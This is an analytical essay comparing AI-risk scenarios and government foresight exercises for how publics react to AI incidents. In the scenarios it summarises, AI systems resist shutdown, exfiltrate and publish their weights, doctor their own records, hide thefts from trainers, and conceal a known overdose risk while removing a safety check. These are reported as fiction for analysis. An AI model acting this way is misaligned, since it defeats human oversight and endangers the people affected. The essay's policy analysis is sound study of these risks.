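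In that ending the anger fades quickly. OpenBrain makes some superficial fixes, and the warning signs disappear. In November most Americans favour negotiating with China, which is offering major concessions for a pause, but the President carries on because America is winning. By December the economy is booming and there is "incredible optimism". People remember predictions of AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes that didn't come true, so they ignore the latest warnings, and their trust grows with each week that nothing goes wrong. In mid-2030 the AI that now runs both countries' chips kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, in the first deadly AI attack the public sees.

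In the slowdown ending, the public has more influence, though still not much. The committee cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated older copies of the model, catch them telling contradictory lies, and persuade OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The public is not satisfied. Some people want AI shut down, while others want to race faster. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to those made during the COVID pandemic.

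By March 2028, AI is voters' top issue and most of them want it to stop. Yet OpenBrain's net approval has recovered to about −20, better than OpenAI's real rating in April 2025. *AI 2027* gives no reason for the recovery. Government oversight may have made the company look safer, or voters may blame the technology more than the firm. Someone following only the approval rating would conclude that the backlash was over.

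Officials then manage the remaining discontent. In May the government announces superhuman AI, and OpenBrain releases a version of it that is secretly instructed to improve public opinion of AI. A treaty with China in July makes Americans optimistic about AI for the first time in years. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. When voters ask who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts without giving details. This mostly satisfies them, and he wins the election easily.

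### 4% or 20%?

The *AI 2027* team's blog post appears to contradict the scenario's October figure, in which 20% of people name AI as the most important problem after the leak. In the post, the team stood by its forecast that only 4% would name AI in Gallup's most-important-problem poll in 2027.

The two numbers are consistent if they describe different months. The team forecast 4% as the public response to AIs with advanced hacking skills, and argued that the response would be small partly because AI's scariest capabilities would stay secret. In the story, they stay secret until October, so 4% is plausible for the months before the leak and 20% for the weeks after it. The 4% is unlikely to be an average for the whole year, because 20% from October to December would make that average 5% even if nobody had named AI before then.

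On this reading, mentions of AI rise fivefold almost overnight in the forecast. Responses to Gallup's poll shifted that quickly after September 11, but those attacks killed thousands of people, while a leaked memo causes no deaths. In the slowdown ending, AI also tops the poll for the first time, at 20%. Other worries would have to be fairly weak for that to happen, since immigration had 20% in February 2026 and still ranked behind government.

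The team also argued that Gallup's poll results are hard to shift. Climate change had received 1% the month before, and the team doubted that a hacking AI would cause more than four times as much concern. The comparison suits a danger people have known about for decades better than one they discover suddenly, which has a much larger effect in AI 2027's own October chapter. The 4% figure therefore depends mainly on the danger staying secret.

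Outside forecasters expected a much higher number without being told to assume a leak. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, drew an estimate of 19.3% for January 2028 from 136 forecasters. This is close to the story's 20%, but that single estimate covers every way the following two and a half years might go, including many with no secret model. The question opened two months after the scenario came out, so some forecasters may have had its figure in mind.

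### Would people be angrier, or calmer?

The host of AI Explained, a YouTube channel, thought AI 2027 underestimated how unhappy people would be about AIs that hack on their own. The team answered with the 4% forecast and its defence. But secrecy hides only OpenBrain's own models. In the story's July 2027, rival companies start selling systems close to what OpenBrain had in January, when its model was nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. If criminals used one of those systems to shut down a hospital, the public would hear about it from the patients. AI 2027 describes no such attack and doesn't explain why none happens, so the objection is stronger than the team's reply allows.

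Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, had the opposite worry. He expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and AI companies to be better liked than OpenBrain is in the scenario. The *AI 2027* team replied by citing OpenAI's rating of −24. That is good evidence about whether people like the company but weak evidence about whether they take AI seriously, since someone might disapprove of OpenAI because they think its products are bad and overhyped.

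Harms also predicted that companies would release models at about Agent-3's level rather than keep them internal. That would weaken the plot more than a difference of a few points in approval ratings, because people who had used each new model would have less to learn from a leak and might get used to AI, as they do in Kokotajlo's earlier story. AI 2027 partly concedes this by having competition push OpenBrain into releasing Agent-3-mini. But Agent-4's misalignment would still be news to people who used its predecessor every day.

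Anton Leicht argued that AI progress tends to slow itself down as AI becomes more important, because nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, computing power shifts from research to serving customers, and society pushes back. The *AI 2027* team agreed that these effects were real and that public unrest could delay AI, though their story includes no such delay. But they replied that most of the important development would happen behind closed doors, before AI use had spread much further. Leicht had expected this answer, and argued that companies would need "fast, successful deployment" to justify the growing investments that progress requires.

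The team thought that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so that the decisive advances would take. Its example was Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion without ever having made a product. But a valuation isn't cash, and OpenBrain is much more expensive to run. In *AI 2027*'s figures for 2026, OpenBrain has $40 billion in annual computing costs and $35 billion in revenue, so customers already cover most of that bill. A company that depends so heavily on sales can't easily hide from the public that buys its products.

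The reply is most convincing if everything happens within a year. AI 2027 says the advances it places in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. At that pace, the 250 people who know about Agent-2 would have to keep quiet for almost four years instead of nine months. Even if each had only a 0.1% chance per year of going to the press, a leak would be more likely than not.

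## Other narratives: accidents, attacks and economic crises in public view

In other stories, the first shock harms people outside the AI company, so no leak is needed to reveal it. If an AI empties a bank account or a faulty update kills a patient, somebody notices, and the company can't hide the harm by firing likely whistleblowers.

The cause may still be hard to see. A patient's family can learn that the dose was too high, but only the hospital and the AI company have the records that would show whether a programmer made a mistake or an AI knowingly took the risk. People who agree that something terrible happened can therefore disagree about what it means. The company may also be able to stop that particular harm from recurring before anyone has established the cause, which leaves people much less to be angry about.

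### Four deaths in a hospital

A participant in the MATS research programme wrote the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) with help from the project's team. It starts from *AI 2027* and changes two main assumptions. Three American companies, OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are within a month of one another, and the misaligned Agent-4 resists being shut down. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the US government responds somewhat more competently.

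The close race brings powerful AI into public view sooner. Some executives want to save computing power for research, but they lose out to others who argue that the companies need the revenue and investment that come from reaching the market first. In May and June 2027, the companies release agents that can do a large fraction of software engineering and other remote work. Unemployment and profits rise sharply, and public opinion of AI plummets.

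A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's agent, Neuro-2, to update a software library in its medication-dispensing systems. Neuro-2 makes the code faster by removing a safety check that rarely triggers. Weeks later, when the system is busy, it dispenses extra doses and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers search the agent's logs and find that it had identified the risk of an overdose, went ahead anyway and didn't tell the engineers. Its training had rewarded speed and had never included the conditions that made this shortcut deadly, so it took the shortcut without intending to hurt anyone.

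News of the deaths spreads fast, but the story leaves out who first connects them to Neuro-2 and how much of the log evidence reaches the public. This matters because people who hear only that an AI wrote bad code may ask for better software testing, while those who hear that it knew about the danger and kept quiet have reason to worry about everything else it does.

Protests follow in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2, and the White House assigns more officials to oversee the AI companies. Congress passes a law that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for national security evaluations and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

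One reader commented that this was far too much reaction to four deaths and guessed that it would take about 10,000. The reader argued that terrorist attacks kill people too, and the news moves on. But the deaths aren't the only cause of the reaction. Anger about unemployment and suicides that people blame on AI has been growing for months, and Congress has long been debating the bill. A few deaths can matter a lot when a subject is already contentious, as two killings by immigration agents probably did in early 2026. The weakness of this defence is that it makes the hospital almost incidental. Some other accident could have set off the same protests, and without the unemployment the reader might well be right.

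The accident also can't reveal Agent-4, which is a different company's internal model. The public still learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo in October, as in *AI 2027*. The author thought the job losses and hospital deaths would "prime" people to respond more aggressively to the leak, and this time the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. It is hard to attribute that order to the deaths, since the author had assumed a more competent government from the start. The President also has another advanced model to fall back on, Elaris's Elara-3, so shutting down the best one is a smaller loss.

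### An AI that disputes the diagnosis

Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model before the memo leaks, and by covering their tracks. When the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for misalignment, Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. The human experts get ambiguous results and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned.

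China then suspends its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. On November 5 it publishes its own weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. The AI itself thereby discloses what is now plainly a loss-of-control incident, and it claims that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. They already fear that the United States will leave them behind, so they have a reason to use it even if they don't believe everything it tells them.

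The conflict becomes violent in December, when Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The major powers sign a treaty by the end of the year and shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI. Officials then tell the public that concerns about Agent-4 were overblown. Most people are relieved, though many in the countries that host Agent-4 remain uneasy. The White House knows that the AIs have privately agreed to divide up the universe beyond Earth, but the public has not been told. Public alarm fades because the fighting has stopped and governments are hiding the rest of what has happened.

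Kokotajlo said these events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's simulations.

### How a patch can end the reaction

Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* that a society can respond to every incident and still lose control of AI. The story, posted on his blog, Cold Takes, gives no dates for its events. He called it his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risk of misaligned AI, but thought the details very unlikely to come true.

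The early problems are mundane. Customer-service AIs give out false information or insult people, companies train them to stop, and complaints fall. Some observers conclude that the market ensures safety, since a company can't sell a product that behaves badly. Later, companies give more capable AIs open-ended tasks such as making money, and some of them break into other people's bank accounts and steal. Others fake data to make their research look successful.

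As before, the companies penalise the stealing, invent simulated situations that might tempt an AI to steal, and train AIs not to steal in those either. Incidents become rarer. But trainers can penalise only the thefts they discover, so an AI might learn either not to steal or to steal only when it is unlikely to be caught. Karnofsky compares the second possibility to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was better than others at hiding it.

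Suppose AIs commit 100 thefts a month and people discover half of them, so the company's chart shows 50. After retraining, the chart shows 5. The AIs may now commit only 10 thefts, with people still discovering half, or they may still commit 100, with people discovering one in twenty. To find out which, someone would have to recheck the month's transactions using a method the AIs hadn't anticipated. That search could find at most 5 more thefts if the AIs had mostly stopped stealing, but as many as 95 if they had learned to hide their thefts.

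In Karnofsky's account of the argument that follows, an enthusiast at an AI company points to the chart and predicts that a large enough model will never cause an incident. A worried colleague replies that the AIs may just be getting cleverer, and mentions researchers who spent a week examining an AI that had stolen money and couldn't explain why it had done so. The enthusiast has a reasonable complaint, because the colleague would presumably have found a rising chart alarming too. The colleague answers that anyone building something this powerful should have to show that the risk is low. They disagree about the burden of proof, which more incident data won't settle. Karnofsky himself thought the case for expecting misalignment was far from conclusive.

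Patching a symptom can end the public reaction while the underlying danger remains. While thefts are in the news, people who want to slow AI down can point to the victims. Once the thefts stop, they have to argue from a danger nobody can see, while their opponents can show a chart of the decline. This can happen without anyone lying, even if the patch completely repairs the original fault. Restoring the hospital's safety check would prevent those overdoses, but it wouldn't stop Neuro-2 from sacrificing safety for speed in some other system.

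After the deaths, NeuroMorph looks for hidden misbehaviour and finds that detected cases of one kind of cheating had fallen recently, largely because the cheating had become harder to catch. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9% and gets good results from probes that flag deception. It still can't rule out that its next model is misaligned in some subtler way, but it doesn't slow down much, and it starts using that model internally because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

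Kokotajlo has applied the same reasoning to a real case. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked him why developers couldn't just fix failures as they came up, as she expected OpenAI to do after a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He replied that a smart, misaligned AI might conceal its failures until it no longer needed to, so developers can't count on seeing their mistakes in time to correct them.

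In Karnofsky's story, visible incidents eventually return, and they are much worse. AIs rob a bank with the help of the AIs that run its security. A new political party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many suspect that AIs have bribed or manipulated its members. People around the world demand an immediate halt. Others call the incidents anomalies or argue that their country has to stay ahead. It is too late in any case, because the AI behind an incident has improved greatly by the time anyone has diagnosed it. Karnofsky added that real progress might be too fast to give even this much warning.

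### Layoffs that no patch can hide

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", describes a harm that is much harder to patch. The investment research firm published it in February, written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and meant it to prepare readers for an unlikely but severe outcome.

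Companies start replacing white-collar workers with AI in early 2026, and investors are delighted. Profits and share prices rise, and companies spend the gains on more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, which cuts the total by about 14%. The workers it laid off spend less, so other companies sell less and cut their own staff to protect their profits. Weak sales would discourage investment in an ordinary recession, but here they give companies another reason to buy AI.

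Workers notice the damage long before it shows up in statistics. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 at Salesforce to $45,000 driving for Uber. Many high earners live on savings for two or three quarters, so their spending looks normal. Investors treat AI as a problem for software companies, and optimists point out that new technology has always created new jobs. New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, and the S&P 500 falls 6% over the following week. In November, defaults on loans to software companies help turn the recession into a financial crash.

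The argument is weakest on what happens to the savings. The company in the example keeps $15 million a year, which becomes profit for its owners or lower prices for its customers, and either group could spend it. Money spent on AI is also income for the people who build chips and data centres. Citrini's crisis happens only if all these people together spend much less than the workers used to. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reported that the trading firm accused the essay of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. By then the essay may already have caused a small shock, as Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly responsible for that week's dip in the markets.

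The usual government remedies for a financial crisis don't address the cause of this one. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to zero and buy up bad loans, but an AI would still do the product manager's old job for $200 a month. Regulators also try tightening the rules for life insurers that hold the failing loans, but this makes the crisis worse by pushing the insurers to raise money or sell assets just as markets are seizing up.

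In one scenario, politicians discuss paying displaced workers with borrowed money and a tax on AI computing, or giving households a share of the returns from AI. The right calls the proposals Marxism, the left suspects that AI companies are writing the rules, and nothing has passed by June 2028. Demonstrators have just blocked the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's San Francisco offices for three weeks, drawing more press coverage than the unemployment figures. Their numbers are still growing, which makes sense because people without an income continue to feel its absence.

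Only the traders in the memo become calmer. When unemployment reaches 10.2%, worse than they expected, the market falls 2%. According to the memo, such a figure would have triggered a circuit breaker six months earlier, the automatic halt in trading that follows a 7% fall, but traders have since grown numb. The small fall is weak evidence of numbness, because shares have already lost 38% from their peak and prices may already have reflected the bad news.

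### A deal with no single trigger

The largest political change in any of these stories doesn't follow a particular disaster. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that American leaders choose wisely, while other countries pursue their own interests.

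In one scenario, public pressure comes from the size of the AI industry, which no whistleblower is needed to reveal. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, millions of AI agents work alongside 165 million Americans in the scenario's 2027, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest topic of the presidential election. The candidates debate five plans, ranging from a lightly regulated race to a global moratorium. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said AI would become a major issue partly because the spending and the companies would be so large.

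Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gave incidents a larger role. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he wrote that several "Mythos moments", a reference to an Anthropic model, convince the US government that the situation is spiralling out of control. He didn't describe any one of them as decisive. Kokotajlo said that basically nothing important happens before the deal with China. The two accounts are compatible if the incidents persuade officials that there is a problem and the election forces them to offer a solution.

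Alarm alone wouldn't be enough to make officials slow down, because they would still fear that China would overtake them. The deal addresses this fear by letting each country inspect the other's data centres. The authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, leaving too few for a secret project to catch up quickly. China has its own fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced deal that keeps the two countries level is attractive to it.

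Kokotajlo now regrets the order of events. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should probably come first, because Americans want it regardless of what China does and it would make a deal easier to reach. Other critics doubt that the scenario's politics are realistic at all. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. A reader of the project's announcement thought candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer, which might be a government takeover of the AI companies.

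Rodriguez and Cox give their odds of something like the Plan A deal happening as 5–20%, while Friedman cites a range of 3–15% for individual authors. He also cites their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander expects political support to fade even if the deal works. He points to the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended its participation in in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Better chips would also make secret projects easier over time. The plan is therefore to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses.

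*AI 2040* doesn't depend on one crisis, but it seems to have been written in preparation for one. Alexander explained its release by citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The other stories fit this view. Congress acts soon after the hospital deaths because it already has a bill, whereas in Citrini's crisis the government is only starting to consider proposals in mid-2028, and the parties can't agree on any.

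### The visible shocks compared

*AI 2027* gives exact poll figures for its public backlash, but the hospital, theft and layoff stories describe public opinion only loosely, through protests and calls for action. That makes it harder to check whether the reactions in those stories are plausible in scale.

| | Karnofsky | AI Futures Project, competing AIs | Citrini Research | AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* |
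|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Default picture if people neglect the risk | Likeliest path under changed assumptions | Exploration of a severe outcome | Recommendation |
| Event | AIs steal from bank accounts | AI removes a safety check from hospital software | Mass layoffs, then a financial crash | No single event; AI's growth and several "Mythos moments" |
| Harm | Stolen money | Four deaths | Lost jobs, income and savings | No specific harm decides it |
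| First to know | Unstated | Unstated; NeuroMorph finds the cause | Laid-off workers | No single discoverer |
| Disclosure route | Unstated | Visible deaths; route for the log evidence unstated | Layoffs, then official statistics | Visible spending and changes at work |
| Reaction and measure | Calls for a halt after later, larger incidents; no figure | Protests in several states | Three-week blockade; shares down 38% | AI is the biggest topic of the 2028 election |
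| What changes | Companies retrain their AIs; no halt | Product withdrawn, new law, $1.5 billion for research | Tighter insurance rules; aid bills stall | US–China deal to slow AI |
| Where the reaction fades | After retraining, because visible incidents fall; later calls for a halt come too late | December 2027, after a treaty and official reassurance | Only among traders, which the memo puts down to numbness | The deal holds in the story, but the authors fear that political tensions and better chips would undo it |

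## Government foresight: scenarios and crisis exercises

In several of these stories, a government benefits more from a crisis if it already has a bill or a plan. Real governments prepare for AI crises with exploratory scenarios, which departments use to check their policies, and simulations, in which officials and experts manage a staged emergency. Neither format gives the public much influence over the outcome, though for different reasons.

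### Five British worlds

Officials at the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, wrote its scenarios for AI in 2030 for other officials. The office published early versions in a discussion paper in October 2023, just before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The full set followed in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office updated it in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), with help from the AI Security Institute and the science ministry.

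For the original set, the analysts chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They defined two extreme answers for each, which gave 32 possible worlds.

The analysts then compared each answer with every other and removed combinations that didn't make sense. If they decided, for example, that very unsafe AI was incompatible with close international cooperation, that one judgement would remove eight worlds, because the other three questions each have two possible answers. The actual process left 13 worlds, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They weren't voting on which worlds were most likely, and the 2026 analysts also declined to estimate likelihoods.

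The update has six uncertainties because the analysts separated job losses from how widely people use AI. They scored each world from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, relative to what they thought plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for adoption means people use AI widely. The table gives the scores for security (whether AI stays under control and how much harm malicious users do) and job displacement, along with the incidents and public attitudes in each world.

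| World in 2030 | Security | Job displacement | Incidents | Public attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected | 4 | 1 | AI agents delete emails and hostile states use AI to sway voters, but there is "limited fallout" | "Public opposition to AI is considerable" and populist parties campaign against its use |
| Open Frontier: progress slows, but powerful models are available to almost anyone | 2 | 3 | Rogue AIs cause service outages, gather resources and evade shutdown | Mixed: most people "love, hate, and fear different applications simultaneously" |
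| Augmented Growth: AI mostly helps workers and the economy booms | 5 | 2 | Earlier "dangerous real-world AI incidents" have led to safer systems | Trust is "reasonably high in light of transformed public services" |
| Transformation Economy: AI replaces many office workers | 4 | 4 | AI is generally safe, but "serious incidents of malicious use persist" | "Large anti-AI protests"; AI is "the decisive political issue" |
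| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at nearly everything | 1 | 5 | The leading AI hides its aims and controls critical systems | "Strong anti-AI sentiment among certain parts of the population", with mass protests |

Public opposition in these scenarios doesn't closely match the severity of the AI incidents. In Open Frontier, AIs escape their operators' control and resist being shut down, yet public opinion is mixed. Opposition is considerable in Slow Burn, even though the security measures mostly work and few people lose their jobs. Protests break out in the two scenarios where AI displaces the most workers, which suggests that the analysts expected job losses to cause more protest than rogue AIs would. The analysts don't explain the opposition in Slow Burn, but AI contributes little to economic growth there, so people may see few benefits to outweigh the nuisance.

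The report's layout may explain some of this. The analysts put public sentiment under adoption, alongside how many consumers and businesses use AI, so they were mainly asking whether people's attitudes would encourage or discourage its use. To show how an accident changes those attitudes, they would have had to follow events in order, but most of each narrative describes conditions in 2030.

In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents drive major progress on technical safety and lead allied countries to agree on shared standards. It is the only one of the five worlds to score 5 for either security or global cooperation, in large part because of these incidents. But the analysts don't describe any of the incidents, so a reader can't tell how many people were hurt, how the news got out or whether voters demanded the new standards. An official therefore can't learn from the scenario what kind of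 incident leads to better rules.

The American research organisation RAND includes a more drastic example in its set of eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence. In "The Corked Bottle", which RAND summarised in a newsletter, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AI development. Like one of the British scenarios, it shows AI failures making governments cooperate, but the British incidents lead to safety standards rather than a halt.

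### A backlash that can't stop anything

The British scenarios leave out any action by the British government. This makes them useful for testing policies, since a department can add its own policy to each scenario and ask what would happen. But it also means that protests in the scenarios can't lead to a new British law, however large they are.

In an annex, the 2026 analysts listed the conditions their high-adoption scenarios require. One is that public backlash hasn't prevented AI from spreading, and they noted that this holds in all the scenarios. The protests in Transformation Economy therefore can't be evidence that protests would fail to stop AI from spreading, because the analysts assumed they would fail. Elsewhere, they acknowledged that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to government intervention.

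Take-Off, like *AI 2027*, includes a leaked memo. Take-Off's memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy its weights to an outside server to evade oversight. The leak in *AI 2027* leads to subpoenas and an oversight committee, but in Take-Off people dismiss the concerns because of the race with China and because the AI is good at deception. Each incident looks isolated or spurious and each fix appears to work, much as in Karnofsky's story about patches. It is unclear from the report whether the memo reached the public or only circulated among specialists, so the mass protests may be unrelated to it.

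The Government Office for Science suggests that users of the scenarios add shocks of their own, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event that nobody expected. Its example of an unexpected event is universal support for safety standards, so a shock needn't be harmful. The earlier edition had "wildcards" for the same purpose, including the arrival of superintelligence. In another wildcard, people worried about losing their privacy and autonomy start a movement to opt out of AI-based services. The shock there is the public's own behaviour, which is rare in these exercises.

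### How the worlds changed between editions

Public opinion is more hostile in the newer set of scenarios. The 2026 analysts matched four of their worlds to the most similar ones in the original set, so these can be compared. In the original "AI Disappoints", most people are indifferent to AI, although cases of misuse prompt calls for regulation. In its successor, "Slow Burn", there is considerable opposition, along with populist campaigns. The analysts gave both worlds a 1 for capability and a 4 for safety or security, so more dangerous AI can't easily explain the greater hostility.

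The same thing happens in the most advanced world, but the cause is less clear. In the original, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a medical breakthrough has made most people positive about AI, and the worries come from experts. Take-Off has mass protests, but its AI is also much less safe and displaces far more workers. The other two pairs changed less. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" already had a "rampant public backlash" over jobs and poverty, and opinion was already mixed in the "AI 'Wild West'".

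For the original edition, the Government Office for Science also commissioned a consultancy, Thinks, to show the scenarios to 32 members of the public in three places. Each person attended two workshops. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than AI's other features, and they found risks easier to picture than benefits. They thought the government and regulators were responsible for making sure AI is safe and for protecting jobs.

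These are the reactions of real people, but the questions shaped them. In the first workshop, participants compared the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints, but not jobs, so the result can't show whether people would put safety ahead of keeping their work. The office said the research was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. Participants also had time to discuss fictional events calmly, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do just after a real disaster.

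Departments can adapt the scenarios to their own concerns. The health department used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated advanced AI as a given instead of an uncertainty. It looked at how each scenario would affect patients and staff. It checked its work with clinicians, regulators, academics and other experts, but doesn't list patients among the people it consulted.

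### RAND's robot insurgency

Players in a simulation choose what happens next, so the exercise can show which facts they need before they will act. RAND calls its AI simulations "Day After" exercises. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

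RAND runs these exercises for officials, but the government didn't commission the one with the fullest published account. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) state in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND initiated the work and paid for it from its own income and donations. The donors, who included Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, had no influence over the findings. Governments sometimes co-host exercises, as the Canadian government's Privy Council Office did with the Centre for International Governance Innovation for the workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarised in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

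Smith and colleagues thought AI's effects were too uncertain for the United States to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expected policy to develop through crises and specific incidents, and wanted officials to have plans ready. Alexander gave much the same reason for releasing *AI 2040*.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players face a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

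The second turn is set a week later. The government has attributed the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. Their motives are unknown. This is plainly a loss-of-control incident, but the public learns about it in two stages. People first see that there have been deaths. An official investigation then finds the cause, and the government has to decide how to tell the public.

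Most of the players' decisions depended on the cause. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so misjudging the cause in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

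Players therefore looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Once they knew about the rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics. They also wanted to know what motivated the AI and how to communicate with it.

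Players thought the government was badly prepared. It would have trouble shutting down selected vehicles or robots and would need help from their manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Most people with the expertise to study the AI worked in private companies. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications networks they would need to coordinate a response.

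According to the list of participants, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them took part in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The findings are still useful, since an analyst can notice gaps such as the lack of a plan for switching off robots, but they are weaker evidence of what a real committee would recommend.

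### The public in the crisis room

Players discussed the public in only two of the four runs. At first they wanted to prevent a panic that could interfere with their preferred response. After the second turn they also considered what people might do to protect themselves from the AI. Some players thought the government might have to ask civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that the AI could use. Others warned that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. They agreed only that the government would need a way to communicate effectively with people.

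Smith and colleagues concluded that officials would need to track the public's mood and its perception of the threat, but their exercise gave players no information about either. Unless the scenario specified otherwise, players assumed that national politics was much as it was in the year they were playing. They therefore had to imagine any public reaction to the 26 deaths themselves, and in two runs they apparently gave priority to other matters.

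That is understandable in a two-hour game about an ongoing attack. But it means a run in which nobody mentions the public is not a forecast of public calm. The exercise also cannot show whether officials would give in to public pressure, because nobody in it applies any.

### Do exercises follow officials' powers?

The choice of inject may reflect officials' preference for rehearsing emergencies they already have powers and procedures for. In a cyberattack, they have agencies to call and networks to defend, but they have no standard procedure for a country that has lost faith in AI. If this explanation is right, we would expect the public to appear in exercises only as a source of pressure on the players.

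The players' behaviour slightly supports the explanation that familiar procedures led RAND to choose a cyberattack. When they wanted to know which infrastructure to protect, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. This shows that familiar procedures influenced their response, but because they had already received the inject, it doesn't show why RAND chose a cyberattack.

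RAND gave different reasons for its choice of scenario. Smith and colleagues chose it because experts often discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as major national security risks. They also reasoned that a rogue AI would have to act through computer systems, at least at first. They ran the exercise to find out which powers and plans were missing, and the players found many gaps. An emergency the government could already handle would have made little sense for that purpose.

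These exercises also cover problems other than cyberattacks and failing infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND exercise that led to proposals for better biological surveillance, early warning systems and counterintelligence. The British scenarios cover unemployment, election interference and young people's dependence on AI companions, and most of these problems have no emergency procedure.

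Officials' responsibilities explain the choices better than their powers do. The two differ when, for example, a minister is responsible for unemployment but has no good way to reduce it. RAND looked for participants whose work touched on AI or national security, and invited agencies including the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. Britain's education, health, business and justice ministries contributed to its workshops, and the resulting scenarios contain much more about schools, hospitals and jobs.

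The format also affects which shocks are staged. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that every exercise in the series begins with an acute crisis for national or economic security. Players with two hours need something sudden to respond to. A gradual loss of trust could be just as important, but it would be hard to say when the committee should meet. The British analysts don't have this problem, because they can describe the results of a decade of slow change in a paragraph.

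A crisis exercise also needs an emergency that the players can see, which may make it misleading about loss of control. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Respondents disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. If it wouldn't, there might be no burning vehicles in Los Angeles and no reason for the committee to meet. Organisers could still stage a hidden failure by giving players a few ambiguous reports, but the players might reasonably decide to do nothing, and the organisers would learn less about emergency plans.

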